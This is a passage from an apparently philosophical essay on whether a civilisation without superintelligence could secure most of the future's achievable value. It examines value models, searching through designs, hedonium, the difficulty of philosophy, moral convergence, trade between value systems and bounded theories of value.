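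The model cannot represent a future that is worse than nothing, because it multiplies scores between 0 and 1, and their product is never negative. Yet a civilisation could spread suffering wildlife to other planets, or run vast numbers of digital minds in misery. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix the model, since two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a world with two disasters would be rated as good. A better model would total the good and the bad separately, then subtract the bad from the good.

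The working formula has the same weakness. If the average unit of resource produced slightly more harm than good, say −1% of the possible value, then with an 80% chance of keeping control, securing half the resources would give −0.4% and securing all of them would give −0.8%. Faster ships and better factories therefore help only if the resources they secure do more good than harm on average.

A future civilisation might also contain several societies, each with its own scores. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Dichotomy, the view that futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, partly because different groups may end up with different shares of the resources. On a linear view, a group that controls a tenth of the galaxies and makes no mistakes secures 10% of the value, whatever everyone else does. In the five-factor model, if a hundred groups each had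 an equal share and their own random scores, the total would nearly always be within a few percentage points of the average, making both a near-best future and the loss of almost everything practically impossible.

### Searching through a billion designs

Even a society with no moral blind spots would have to find out which use of resources does the most good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses are probably far better than almost all others, and that the number of possible uses is astronomically large. The gain from a longer search depends on how much the possible uses differ in value.

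As an illustration, suppose that value per unit of resource is lognormal across designs, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Call the standard deviation of the natural logarithm the spread. At a spread of 1, about two thirds of designs are within a factor of 2.7 of the median. On the bell curve, a one-in-a-thousand design is 3.09 standard deviations above the middle and a one-in-a-billion design is 6.00 above it, so

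advantage of the one-in-a-billion design = e^(spread × (6.00 − 3.09))

| Spread | One-in-a-thousand design ÷ median | One-in-a-billion design ÷ median | One-in-a-billion ÷ one-in-a-thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 22 | 400 | 18 |
| 2 | 480 | 160,000 | 340 |
| 3 | 10,600 | 65 million | 6,100 |

A civilisation that settled for the one-in-a-thousand design would get 23% of the value of the better one at a spread of 0.5, about 5% at a spread of 1, and 0.3% at a spread of 2. Whether ordinary good judgement is nearly enough or nearly worthless therefore depends on the thickness of the tail, which nobody has measured. It isn't clear what one should sample to measure it, since almost all random arrangements of matter are worthless, while the designs a sensible engineer would consider might all be fairly good.

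If the value of designs follows a lognormal distribution, each thousandfold increase in the number searched improves the best one by a smaller factor. At a spread of 1, searching a million designs instead of a thousand makes the best one about 5.3 times better. Going from a million to a billion improves it by a factor of 3.5, and from a billion to a trillion by 2.8. With heavier tails, the factor needn't shrink until the search reaches a physical limit.

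Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence for a thick tail is mostly indirect. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have thick tails. They also quote Dostoevsky, who said that a few seconds of the happiness he felt in connection with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, and if "a few" means five, each of those seconds was worth about 60 million average seconds of the life he would give up. Moorhouse and MacAskill think he was probably exaggerating, but add that other kinds of mind might be capable of much more.

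They also mention a survey in which people compared their most intense experience with their second most intense. Over half said the top one was at least twice as intense. If this is accurate, the distribution of intensity has an extremely thick tail. For a Pareto distribution, in which the share of experiences above an intensity x falls as x^(−a), the chance that the highest value is at least double the second highest is 2^(−a). An even chance implies that a = 1, which would make a one-in-a-billion experience a million times as intense as a one-in-a-thousand one. But when people are asked "how many times more intense?", two is the smallest whole number they can give without calling the experiences equal, so the survey may have measured how people choose numbers. An experience that is twice as intense is also not necessarily twice as good.

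They also argue that uncertainty makes the tail thicker, because if the distribution might have a thick tail, the average over all the possibilities has one too. This is true, but the conclusion depends on what one averages. Suppose spreads of 0.5 and 3 are equally likely. The one-in-a-billion design is then better than the one-in-a-thousand design by an average factor of about 3,100, which suggests that the one-in-a-thousand design is worth only 0.03% as much. Averaging the shares instead gives about 12%, because there is an even chance that the one-in-a-thousand design is worth 23% as much. The question is what share of the achievable value a civilisation would secure, so the second average seems more relevant, and on that measure uncertainty helps the one-in-a-thousand design.

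Searching also does little good if the searcher can't recognise the best design. Suppose a civilisation's scores for designs have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of the designs' true value. The top-scoring design out of a billion would then typically be slightly worse than a true one-in-a-thousand design, however much the designs vary in value. To find something as good as a true one-in-a-billion design, the civilisation would have to score more than 10^32 designs. A better understanding of what is valuable could therefore be worth more than a huge amount of extra searching. Whether people could gain that understanding without superintelligence is a separate question.

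Bensinger compares the best future to a 1000-digit combination lock. The lock has 10^1000 combinations, more than any mind could try. But if each dial clicked at the right digit, a child could open it in at most 10,000 tries. So the difficulty depends less on the length of the combination than on whether we can detect partial success. People who abolished slavery could see that they had made the world better without knowing anything about digital minds, which suggests that we can recognize at least some improvements individually. We may not be able to do this for other questions, such as whether a digital mind feels anything.

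Getting 999 digits of a lock's combination right also achieves nothing, whereas a future full of good lives is clearly worth something. The comparison fits the single best arrangement of matter much better than it fits the value of lesser ones.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) describes a case in which design might matter by many orders of magnitude. For people who care only about the total of pleasure minus pain, life on Earth is a very inefficient use of energy. It captures a tiny fraction of sunlight, and most of what it captures does not power nervous systems. Running animal minds on efficient computers would do better, and software built only for pleasure would do better still.

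Shulman called hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy "hedonium", and its opposite, which produces as much pain as possible, "dolorium". If a civilisation devoted a significant share of its resources to either, everything else would hardly affect the total, which would come to roughly

(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

where H and D are the units of pleasure and pain produced per joule.

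Suppose that hedonium yields a thousand times as much pleasure per joule as ordinary digital life. A civilisation that gave it 0.1% of its energy would get as much pleasure from that share as from everything else, but its total would be only about 0.2% of what it could have had by using all its energy for hedonium. If H equals D and the same share went to dolorium instead, the pain would cancel out the happiness of everyone else. The possibility of negative value therefore matters most when value depends heavily on how resources are arranged, because a civilisation that can find the best arrangement can probably also find the worst.

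Shulman's default guess is that H and D are equal. Injury may hurt people more than anything pleases them because a creature loses more offspring by dying than it gains from a single mating, but designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. The writer Gwern disagreed in the comments, arguing that far more physical states kill an organism than keep it healthy, so good mental states may also be rarer and harder to maintain than bad ones. Shulman answered that evolution had linked pain to bodily damage and that artificial minds needn't have this link. Another commenter doubted that much hedonium or dolorium would exist. In open competition, civilisations that used their energy for bliss would fall behind those that used it for growth, and the most likely reason to make dolorium would be to threaten people who cared about it.

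The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) makes the more basic objection that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He asks whether a joule could produce more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride, which nobody can answer without defining the units. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice. A machine could perhaps have a huge number of these differences without feeling anything we would recognise as great joy, and Knutsson suggests that some people would think it had cheated. He also notes that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build than hardware for pleasure, even if both ran equally well.

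His objection applies to much more than pleasure and pain. The search table makes sense only if one design can be 340 times as good as another. If value doesn't come in such quantities, nobody can measure the spread, and the claim that the best use of a star is a thousand times better than a good one has no clear meaning.

Some theories of pleasure also set a low limit on how good an experience can be. Vinding's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, discusses the view that people mostly seek relief from unmet needs, so nothing is better than complete contentment. Some Epicureans similarly held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. On such a view, an ordinary person who is completely contented already has the best possible experience, and there is no thick tail of much better experiences like the one Dostoevsky seemed to describe.

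### Do ordinary good lives already capture most of it?

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define how much a future is worth. If a future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, then any gamble with more than a 10% chance of the best future, and extinction otherwise, is better than getting the lesser future for certain. They admit that this makes their view hard to accept, since most people would consider it monstrous to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a chance at something better if the gamble carried even a 40% chance of extinction.

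People's attitudes to gambles about their own lives seem to support the same conclusion. Almost everyone with a pleasant life would refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of dying tonight and a 1% chance of a perfect life, so they apparently think their current lives are worth much more than 1% of a perfect one. This is weak evidence, since people dislike risk and have never experienced a perfect life.

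Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the intuition is a psychological illusion. People tend to believe that life would be almost perfect if they had just one more thing, and when they get it they want something else. Someone who reached the common-sense utopia might likewise discover how much better things could be. But this tendency shows only that people keep finding possible improvements, not that those improvements would be worth a hundred times more than what they already have.

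A stronger reply is that the intuition is about value per life, while the formula uses value per joule. Suppose the best possible life is only three times as good as an ordinary happy one. If both need the same energy, a civilisation that fills its computers with ordinary happy people gets a third of the achievable value. If the best life needs a thousandth of the energy, the same civilisation gets about 0.03%, even though each of its people has a life a third as good as the best possible one.

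In a narrow-machine future, most of this gap would come from feeding biological bodies. A digital-minds future closes that part of the gap without improving on human nature. The remaining gap is between an emulated human brain and the smallest, simplest system whose experiences are worth as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a brief experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube as one possible best use of matter. If a mind that small can matter as much as a person, ordinary good lives are a wasteful use of a star's energy. But there may be little left to gain if minds have to be about as complex as ours before their lives are worth much.

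## Could people with ordinary tools do the searching and reflecting themselves?

Searching through more designs helps little without a better understanding of what makes a life or a world valuable. Reflection, the work of reaching that understanding and correcting mistaken values, has gone slowly so far. Some writers think this is because of the limits of the human brain. If they are right, superintelligence would be hard to replace. Others think people could do the work themselves, given enough people and enough time.

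### Why philosophy is slow

Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, claimed that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, listed five ways in which a civilisation with advanced AI might get those answers:

- People solve the problems first and program the solutions into the AI.
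- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
- The AI learns to do philosophy from people, or uses simulations of people.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before settling space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on the problems, perhaps with help from AI.
- AI systems stay obedient to their users. Some users care about philosophy, and the AI protects them and their share of the universe until they have solved it.

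Dai expects something to go wrong along each of these routes, because developers compete and coordination is hard. But his argument doesn't show that superintelligence is necessary. People could follow the fourth route with ordinary tools, and the others all rely on people to do or guide much of the philosophy. He also fears that if developers spend more on AI's technical ability than on its philosophical ability, because customers pay more for technical ability, a civilisation's power will grow faster than its understanding of what to do with it.

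In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, also from 2019, Dai tried to explain why philosophy takes so long. Philosophers have no agreed method for settling disputes, as mathematicians do with proofs, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument would be enough. He compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its answer. The computer solves the problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody watching can be sure that it has settled. He thinks individual people have little chance of reaching justified confidence on many philosophical problems, even if they spend their whole lives on them.

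Working memory is another constraint. Paper can store a long argument, but somebody still has to see how its parts fit together, and people can think about only a few things at once. Bostrom speculated in *Superintelligence* that the human brain may be unsuited to philosophy. In the passage that Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) quotes, he compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all.

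If the obstacle is people's lack of brainpower, a superintelligence should do much better. If philosophy lacks a way of checking answers, a superintelligence would produce arguments faster but might not know when it had finished either. A commenter on Dai's post thought machines could do much better than people precisely because people are barely capable of philosophy. Another asked whether so much philosophy is needed for a "pretty good" future or only for the best possible one. Dai conceded a significant chance that solving the problems well enough for a pretty good future isn't very hard. But a pretty good future could still have only a small share of the achievable value if the best use of resources is far better than a good one.

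### Experiences nobody can imagine

Forethought points out that computers could probably support a vast range of experiences that no one has had. Some may be hard to discover, and a person might have to become somebody else to have others, just as a bat would have to stop being a bat to know what it is like to be human. If the best experiences are like this, people can't judge them by imagining them.

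But a mind can have experiences alien to ours without being more intelligent than we are. Bats, which are less intelligent than we are, find their way by echoes, and that presumably feels like something. A civilisation without superintelligence could build digital minds with new senses or emotions and ask them about their lives. People would struggle to know how far to trust the answers, since a designer can make a mind that calls every experience wonderful. A superintelligence would have a similar problem with minds very different from its own. It would have a clear advantage only in judging experiences that require superintelligence.

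### Handing the question to a machine

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that people should delegate the question to an AI, which would work out what they would ask for if they knew more, thought faster, had characters closer to those they wish they had, and had spent longer growing up together. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, the AI would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole, find the desires that converge, and base its goals on them. For example, if better-informed people of every culture came to care about digital minds, the AI would care about them too. It would not force one religion on everybody if better-informed people still disagreed about religion.

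An older version of the LessWrong entry lists two main problems: writing such a program with ordinary programming skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and human values might not converge. Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. He had confused a procedure for starting an AI off with a description of a nice place to live. The programming problem looks less hopeless now that language models can learn a great deal from text about what people want, but human values still might not converge.

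Delegation also works only if the machine can do the philosophy. To predict what wiser people would conclude, it presumably has to be about as wise as they would be.

We may find it hard even to say what the machine should do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, Conitzer sets aside whether a superintelligence would obey us and asks what we could usefully tell it. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs from the humans' point of view.

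In one memoir, the humans do only what ants understand. They build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when a mysterious illness kills the colonies. In another, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them, release them beside the colonies and then kill them. The ants would hate this if they could understand it. Other humans can study as much as they like but may act only in ways that ants recognise. For example, they may lead an infected ant away from the nest but may not develop a fungicide.

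The last memoir comes closest to Yudkowsky's proposal. A council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. After some controversy, it decides to send a few ants into space at nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop at an accelerated rate. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaningful answer, because ants that understood these options would have to be very different from real ones. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mostly on its own view of what is good for them.

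He suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", by analogy with computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. Giving a far superior mind really good instructions might require answering all the sensible questions in philosophy. If so, people who delegated to avoid those questions would have to face them anyway.

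The comparison with ants may exaggerate the difficulty, since people, unlike ants, can ask for explanations. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will surpass us only modestly, so that a talented person who studied one topic for a lifetime could nearly keep up. People could then still give useful guidance. He finds such a small gap implausible, partly because humans appeared so recently and still struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively. But if people could nearly keep up with a machine, they could also do without it more easily. The case for delegating is strongest when AI far surpasses us, but that is also when it is hardest to instruct.

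The exception is moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, a superintelligence might discover the moral facts with little instruction. Conitzer then asks whether we would accept the result if the right thing to do turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

### Doing it the long way

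Soares concedes that enough patient people could do much of this work without superintelligence. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has long worked on existential risk, recommended something similar in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then have a "long reflection" on what the best future would be, and only then try to achieve it. MacAskill also discusses the long reflection in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Dai thinks he got the idea from an interview with MacAskill. Neither Ord nor MacAskill meant it as an argument against superintelligence, and people could consult a superintelligence during the reflection if they had one. The question here is how far they would get without one.

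Part of the answer depends on how much of the thinking has to happen in order, because nobody can reply to an argument before somebody else has made it. As a rough model:

time needed = sequential work + divisible work ÷ number of thinkers

Suppose settling the important questions takes a billion years of human thought, 100,000 of which have to happen in sequence. A billion people would finish in about 100,001 years, and a trillion people would finish only about a year earlier. A trillion digital people running a thousand times faster than brains would need about 100 years. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that extra thinkers soon stop helping, and that extra speed mainly matters to a civilisation that can't wait. A hundred thousand years is 0.01% of the time Earth may stay habitable.

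The model fails if some steps are too large for any human mind. Short lives could make a step too large even if the brain itself is good enough. Every new philosopher has to learn what earlier ones worked out, and if that takes 80 years, biological people will die before they can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that American inventors were getting older at their first invention, which he attributed to the growing amount they had to learn. Specialising helps with inventions, but it helps less with a question like how to weigh freedom against happiness, where somebody has to judge the whole. Longer lives or digital minds would remove this limit without making anyone cleverer.

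People can also learn by trying different ways of living. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued for a "morally exploratory" world, in which many societies try out different values and institutions and better ideas can gradually prevail. Soares hopes that dissatisfied groups will leave and organise themselves in other ways, which would have a similar effect. A civilisation spread over a billion star systems could run a vast number of these experiments without superintelligence.

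Such experiments would reveal some mistakes much more reliably than others. Forethought notes that much past moral progress happened because oppressed people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens and people who don't exist can't do this, and a company could design digital servants who never complain and even enjoy serving. If a society's main fault is that it is too small or treats contented digital minds as property, nobody will emigrate because of it. An experiment meant to inform others also has to end at some point, and a society that locks in its values early may never look at the results.

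### Tools that help people reason

Much moral disagreement is about facts or logic. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and Forethought thinks AI is well suited to clearing up disputes like this. That doesn't require superintelligence. A forecasting program could narrow the dispute about consequences, and another program could search someone's stated principles for contradictions even if it were worse than that person at everything else. The same tools could also do harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says humanity will have to work out how to use AI to improve society's collective reasoning rather than distort it.

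*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes two ways to build AI that does philosophy itself. In one, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they argue, without requiring a particular conclusion. Developers use the grades to produce better systems, which then grade the next generation. This relies on people recognising better philosophy than they can write, which seems possible up to a point. Most philosophy students can see that Derek Parfit was very good, even though they can't match him.

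Moorhouse doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough, according to the summary of a Forethought podcast episode. Small errors could build up. If each generation passed on 95% of its good judgement and nothing replaced the rest, 36% would remain after 20 generations. Human teachers have the same problem with their students, although students sometimes correct their teachers.

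The other plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several systems to reason in different ways, such as giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask the most successful ones about ethics. Shulman's version uses superintelligences, but people could try the same test on weaker systems. The plan may fail in either case, since reasoning that works for predicting elections may not work for deciding whether equality matters for its own sake.

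Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. If AI becomes only somewhat better than the best human philosophers, he expects the world to make sensible decisions but still lose most of the expected value, because such systems would probably disagree with each other as human philosophers do. If he is right, ordinary tools would help people reflect on moral questions but would not let them complete that reflection.

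His impression is that current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. There is some experimental evidence too, though it measures slightly different things. Dillion and colleagues (2025) showed 900 Americans GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas alongside the advice that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave in The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. On average, the participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. But people's approval isn't a good test of moral truth, since most people in 1700 would have approved of advice that we now find appalling.

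Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a weakness that such ratings would miss. They gave language models and people the same moral dilemmas and varied the wording. The models were more biased towards inaction than people were. They were also biased towards answering "no", so some gave different advice when asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to perform it. This difference in wording shouldn't matter to a reasoner trying to find out what is right.

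Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) tested models on decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Some questions had uncontroversial answers, while others were ones on which experts disagree. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions also tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. This might be slight evidence that abler reasoners converge, but it might equally be because developers train their models on much the same text.

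The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones reason much better on problems with known solutions. But even stronger models have no answer key for ethics. Developers could even train models not to give good answers. The same Forethought episode discusses the possibility that people will select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre.

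### When does a crowd become a superintelligence?

A trillion digital people with excellent tools and institutions might out-think today's civilisation by a wide margin. At the 700 watts per mind estimated earlier, they would need about 35 times as much power as the world uses now, but only about two trillionths of the Sun's output. Whether they would already be a superintelligence depends on which of Bostrom's definitions one uses.

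Under the EA Forum wiki's definition, taken from Bostrom's 2014 book, a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any current cognitive system in many very general domains. The trillion people could meet this condition. They couldn't meet the 1998 definition, because it requires an intellect and a society isn't one.

| Who does the reflecting | Bostrom's 1998 definition | Bostrom's 2014 forms |
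|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people with ordinary tools | not superintelligent | probably none |
| A trillion digital people at human speed, well organised | not superintelligent | collective |
| One digital person at a thousand times human speed | arguable | speed |
| A single mind that understands what no team of humans could | superintelligent | quality |

The word "current" also makes the 2014 boundary depend on the date. To people who lived before writing, modern science might have looked like a collective superintelligence, though scientists don't think of themselves that way.

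Two people could agree that a trillion digital minds would find the best use of a galaxy in 100,000 years and still disagree about whether finding it requires superintelligence. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, warns of a related confusion, in which writers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and then switch between that and the narrower sense of cognitive ability. In the broad sense, any civilisation that worked out how to use the universe well would be extremely intelligent, so the claim that only great intelligence could do it would be almost true by definition. The claim has substance only in the narrower sense, where it means that individual minds must have much greater cognitive ability than ours.

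The remaining question is whether reflection needs quality superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes as at least as fast as a human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5* reports that collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks that can be divided into parts and done in parallel. Checking arguments and collecting examples can be divided this way, but deciding what they add up to may not be. As evidence that individual brains matter, Bostrom notes that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers still far outdo other animals without a large society to draw on. A trillion chimpanzees would presumably not invent ethics, but that doesn't show that a trillion humans would get stuck, because humans have already invented ethics and can at least state the questions they can't answer.

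### Knowing what is good and wanting it

Even if a civilisation found out, with or without superintelligence, which future would be best, people would still have to want it. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who helps the poor and believes this is the best thing to do. If she learned that something else was better, she might carry on as before, or she might switch because she cared about doing whatever was best. In the second case, philosophers would say she wants the good "de dicto".

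Forethought thinks that few people want the good in this way, and sees no reason to expect superintelligent advice to change this. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Someone buying a partner a birthday present might suspect that they would spend the money differently after countless years of ethical reflection, but would probably buy the present anyway. Even an adviser with excellent arguments might fail, like someone trying to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

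Wealth might help, because people soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves and could then spend the rest on others. So far this hasn't happened on a large scale. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some people may also have selfish wishes that never run out, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

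People's agreement that health, wealth and freedom are good is weak evidence that they will agree later, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, a person who values only pleasure and a person who values getting what you want will start to build very different worlds. Forethought compares this to two walkers who set off from the same spot. They will be close together after 10 metres whatever their directions, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. On this view, more reflection could increase disagreement, and superintelligence would let people reflect further.

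The spread of liberal values is also weak evidence that people will converge on the right ones. Liberal values might have spread because of who industrialised first and who won particular wars, or because they suited industrial economies. Neither explanation implies that values will keep improving in a very different economy.

Forethought's main argument is that if moral facts exist, they are probably strange to us, and people may ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are no such facts, and what is good for you to promote depends on what you would value after reflecting in your own preferred way, different people will probably end up with different values. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences is best. Such disagreement would also undermine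 coherent extrapolated volition, because the desires that everyone shared after reflection might be too few to determine what to build.

The argument seems stronger for the exact best future than for a very good one. Two people who disagree about the best experience might each think the other's choice was half as good as their own, in which case either could be put in charge without losing most of the value. Forethought relies here on the earlier claim that near-best futures are a very narrow target.

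In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. As he considered these arguments, he raised his estimate to nearly 10%, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10%. These estimates are for a world that probably develops superintelligence. If they are about right, a civilisation without it could match the average outcome by realising a tenth of the achievable value, which is much easier than matching the best outcome.

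### Trade between value systems

People who never agree can still make deals. Forethought imagines a society where most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group wants to fill as much space as possible with happy beings. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Forethought considers such deals the most promising route to a mostly-great future if such futures are hard to reach.

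Deals are harder when both sides always want more resources, but they may still find something that satisfies both. Suppose one group values only bliss and another, with equal resources, values only wisdom. If each uses its own resources separately, it achieves half of what it could have with everything. But if a being who is both blissful and wise takes only 20% more resources to create than one who is just blissful or just wise, the groups can pool their resources to create such beings, and each achieves 1/1.2, or 83%. Two groups who worship different gods, and think only their own god deserves worship, can't make such a deal. Forethought suspects that groups with exacting and expansive aims will usually resemble the worshippers.

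In that case, much depends on how many resources the people with the right values hold before any trade. Forethought guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up roughly 10 in N of those who always want more resources. If one person in a thousand were altruistic, that would be 1%. Superintelligence could lower this share, because better advice and enormous wealth may lead many more people to always want more. The share with the right values would be smaller still if the altruists disagreed with each other or were wrong.

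Superintelligence would make trade easier. Forethought expects it to allow unbreakable contracts and to provide negotiators who look for every possible deal at almost no cost. Ordinary software could do much of this searching, as it already does for airline seats and advertising. Enforcing an agreement for a million years would be harder, and a civilisation without superintelligence would probably lose some good deals because neither side could trust the other.

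The same inability could protect it from extortion. If one person cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources. Forethought warns that on many moral views, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Anyone who can make an unbreakable promise can probably make an unbreakable threat too, so superintelligence would strengthen both unless people agreed on a way to prevent threats.

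## How does the answer change with the theory of value?

People who agree on what a civilisation will build can still disagree about how much of the achievable value it secures, because they add up value in different ways. We can see how much this matters by keeping one future fixed and changing only the theory of value. Suppose a civilisation without superintelligence secures half of the resources that the best feasible future would use, gets 1% of the best possible value from each unit, and never loses control.

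### One future under two kinds of view

On a linear view, this civilisation gets 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of the achievable value. On a bounded view, value rises towards a ceiling, for example along this curve:

V = 1 − exp(−x/s)

Here x is the share of achievable value on the linear view (0.005 in this case), and s sets how soon value levels off. Each time x grows by s, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks by about 63%. When s is large, even the best feasible future falls well short of the ceiling, so the table gives the example future's value as a fraction of the best feasible future's value.

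| s | Share of achievable value |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| no ceiling (linear) | 0.5% |

So knowing that value is bounded isn't enough to work out how much of it ordinary automation could secure. If s is 0.001, ordinary automation secures practically all of it, but if s is 0.1, it loses 95%. The reader of Soares's essay had noticed this too, and gave very different odds of a Strong Utopia depending on whether and how soon value levels off.

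Common sense suggests a very small s. Suppose a hundred billion happy people around one star would already achieve half of the possible value. Ten such systems would then achieve 99.9% of it, and the example future would reach the ceiling even if it used its resources a billion times less efficiently. The reachable universe has so many stars that s would then be around 10^-21 or lower. The example future gets between 5% and 95% of the possible value only if s lies between about 0.0017 and 0.1, a tiny part of the range that people might find plausible. For most values of s, it gets either nearly all of the possible value or not much more than the linear 0.5%.

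The choice of s also determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose an attempt to build superintelligence would lead either to the best feasible future or to extinction. On the linear view, it would be worth giving up the example future for any chance of success above 0.5%. With s at 0.001, the chance would have to be above 99.3%.

### Which views are hard to satisfy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures come close to the best in value, and "fussy" if only a narrow range do. To test a view, they imagine the futures that are likely if humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcome. If fewer than about 1% of these futures would be mostly-great on that view, it is fussy. They consider only views that rank every pair of gambles consistently, which excludes views on which some futures can't be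 compared.

Linear views are fussy because a mostly-great future has to use most of the available resources and use them in very nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, several times Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate for probes travelling at 99% of light speed. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value. Someone with a linear view would therefore prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia in the Solar System. Many people find this preference fanatical, and it is one of the main reasons to think value is bounded.

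But a bounded view can be just as demanding as a linear one if the bound applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, so humanity could change the total only slightly. If value follows a smooth curve, it is almost linear over such a small range, and Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that this kind of view is linear in practice.

Whether this is right depends on the curve. If value follows x ÷ (x + s), with s = 0.001, the example future gets 83% of the achievable value when humanity is alone. If the universe already contains a thousand civilisations as good as the best feasible future, the example future gets 0.5%, the same as on the linear view. On the exponential curve, it gets 99.3% in both cases, because the other civilisations reduce the value of the example future and of the best future by the same factor. The exponential curve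 gives the linear answer only when the ceiling is too high for one civilisation to get near it, but that is a natural assumption if the ceiling applies to an entire universe.

Alternatively, the ceiling can apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to judging one bubble in the ocean without asking how many others there are. They object that people with this view may choose an option even when another is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness, and more likely to reach some.

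Even then, much depends on how the view handles bad things. It could subtract the bads from the goods and apply the curve to the result, or it could apply a curve to each before subtracting. Suppose the example future contains good things worth 0.005 on the linear scale and bad things worth a tenth as much.

| s | Subtract first, then apply the curve | Apply the curves, then subtract |
|---|---|---|
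| 0.001 | 98.9% | 60% |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% | 0.7% |

Lowering the ceiling makes the future look better by the first method and much worse by the second. In the second, the goods were already close to their ceiling, so only the bads have room to grow. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this second method, which counts goods and bads separately, more natural. In their example, if a common-sense utopia around one star is halfway to the ceiling, one star system's worth of bad things is enough to stop a civilisation that fills the reachable universe from being mostly-great. On such a view, people without superintelligence wouldn't have to discover the best use of a star, but they would have to keep cruelty out of almost every star system.

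Subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling avoids this problem but creates another. A million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equally intense happiness would cancel out, so adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would turn a worthless total into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange. They conclude that a view is easygoing only if it has a low ceiling, applies it to the difference humanity makes, and subtracts bads from goods first. They consider such views implausible.

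Easygoing views are rare among the kinds listed in their survey, but a rare kind of view can still be quite likely to be right. Someone who is sure that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a 0.001% chance of something grander has a good reason to accept a low ceiling on value, and may be willing to tolerate the strange case of the two million galaxies.

### Averaging over theories

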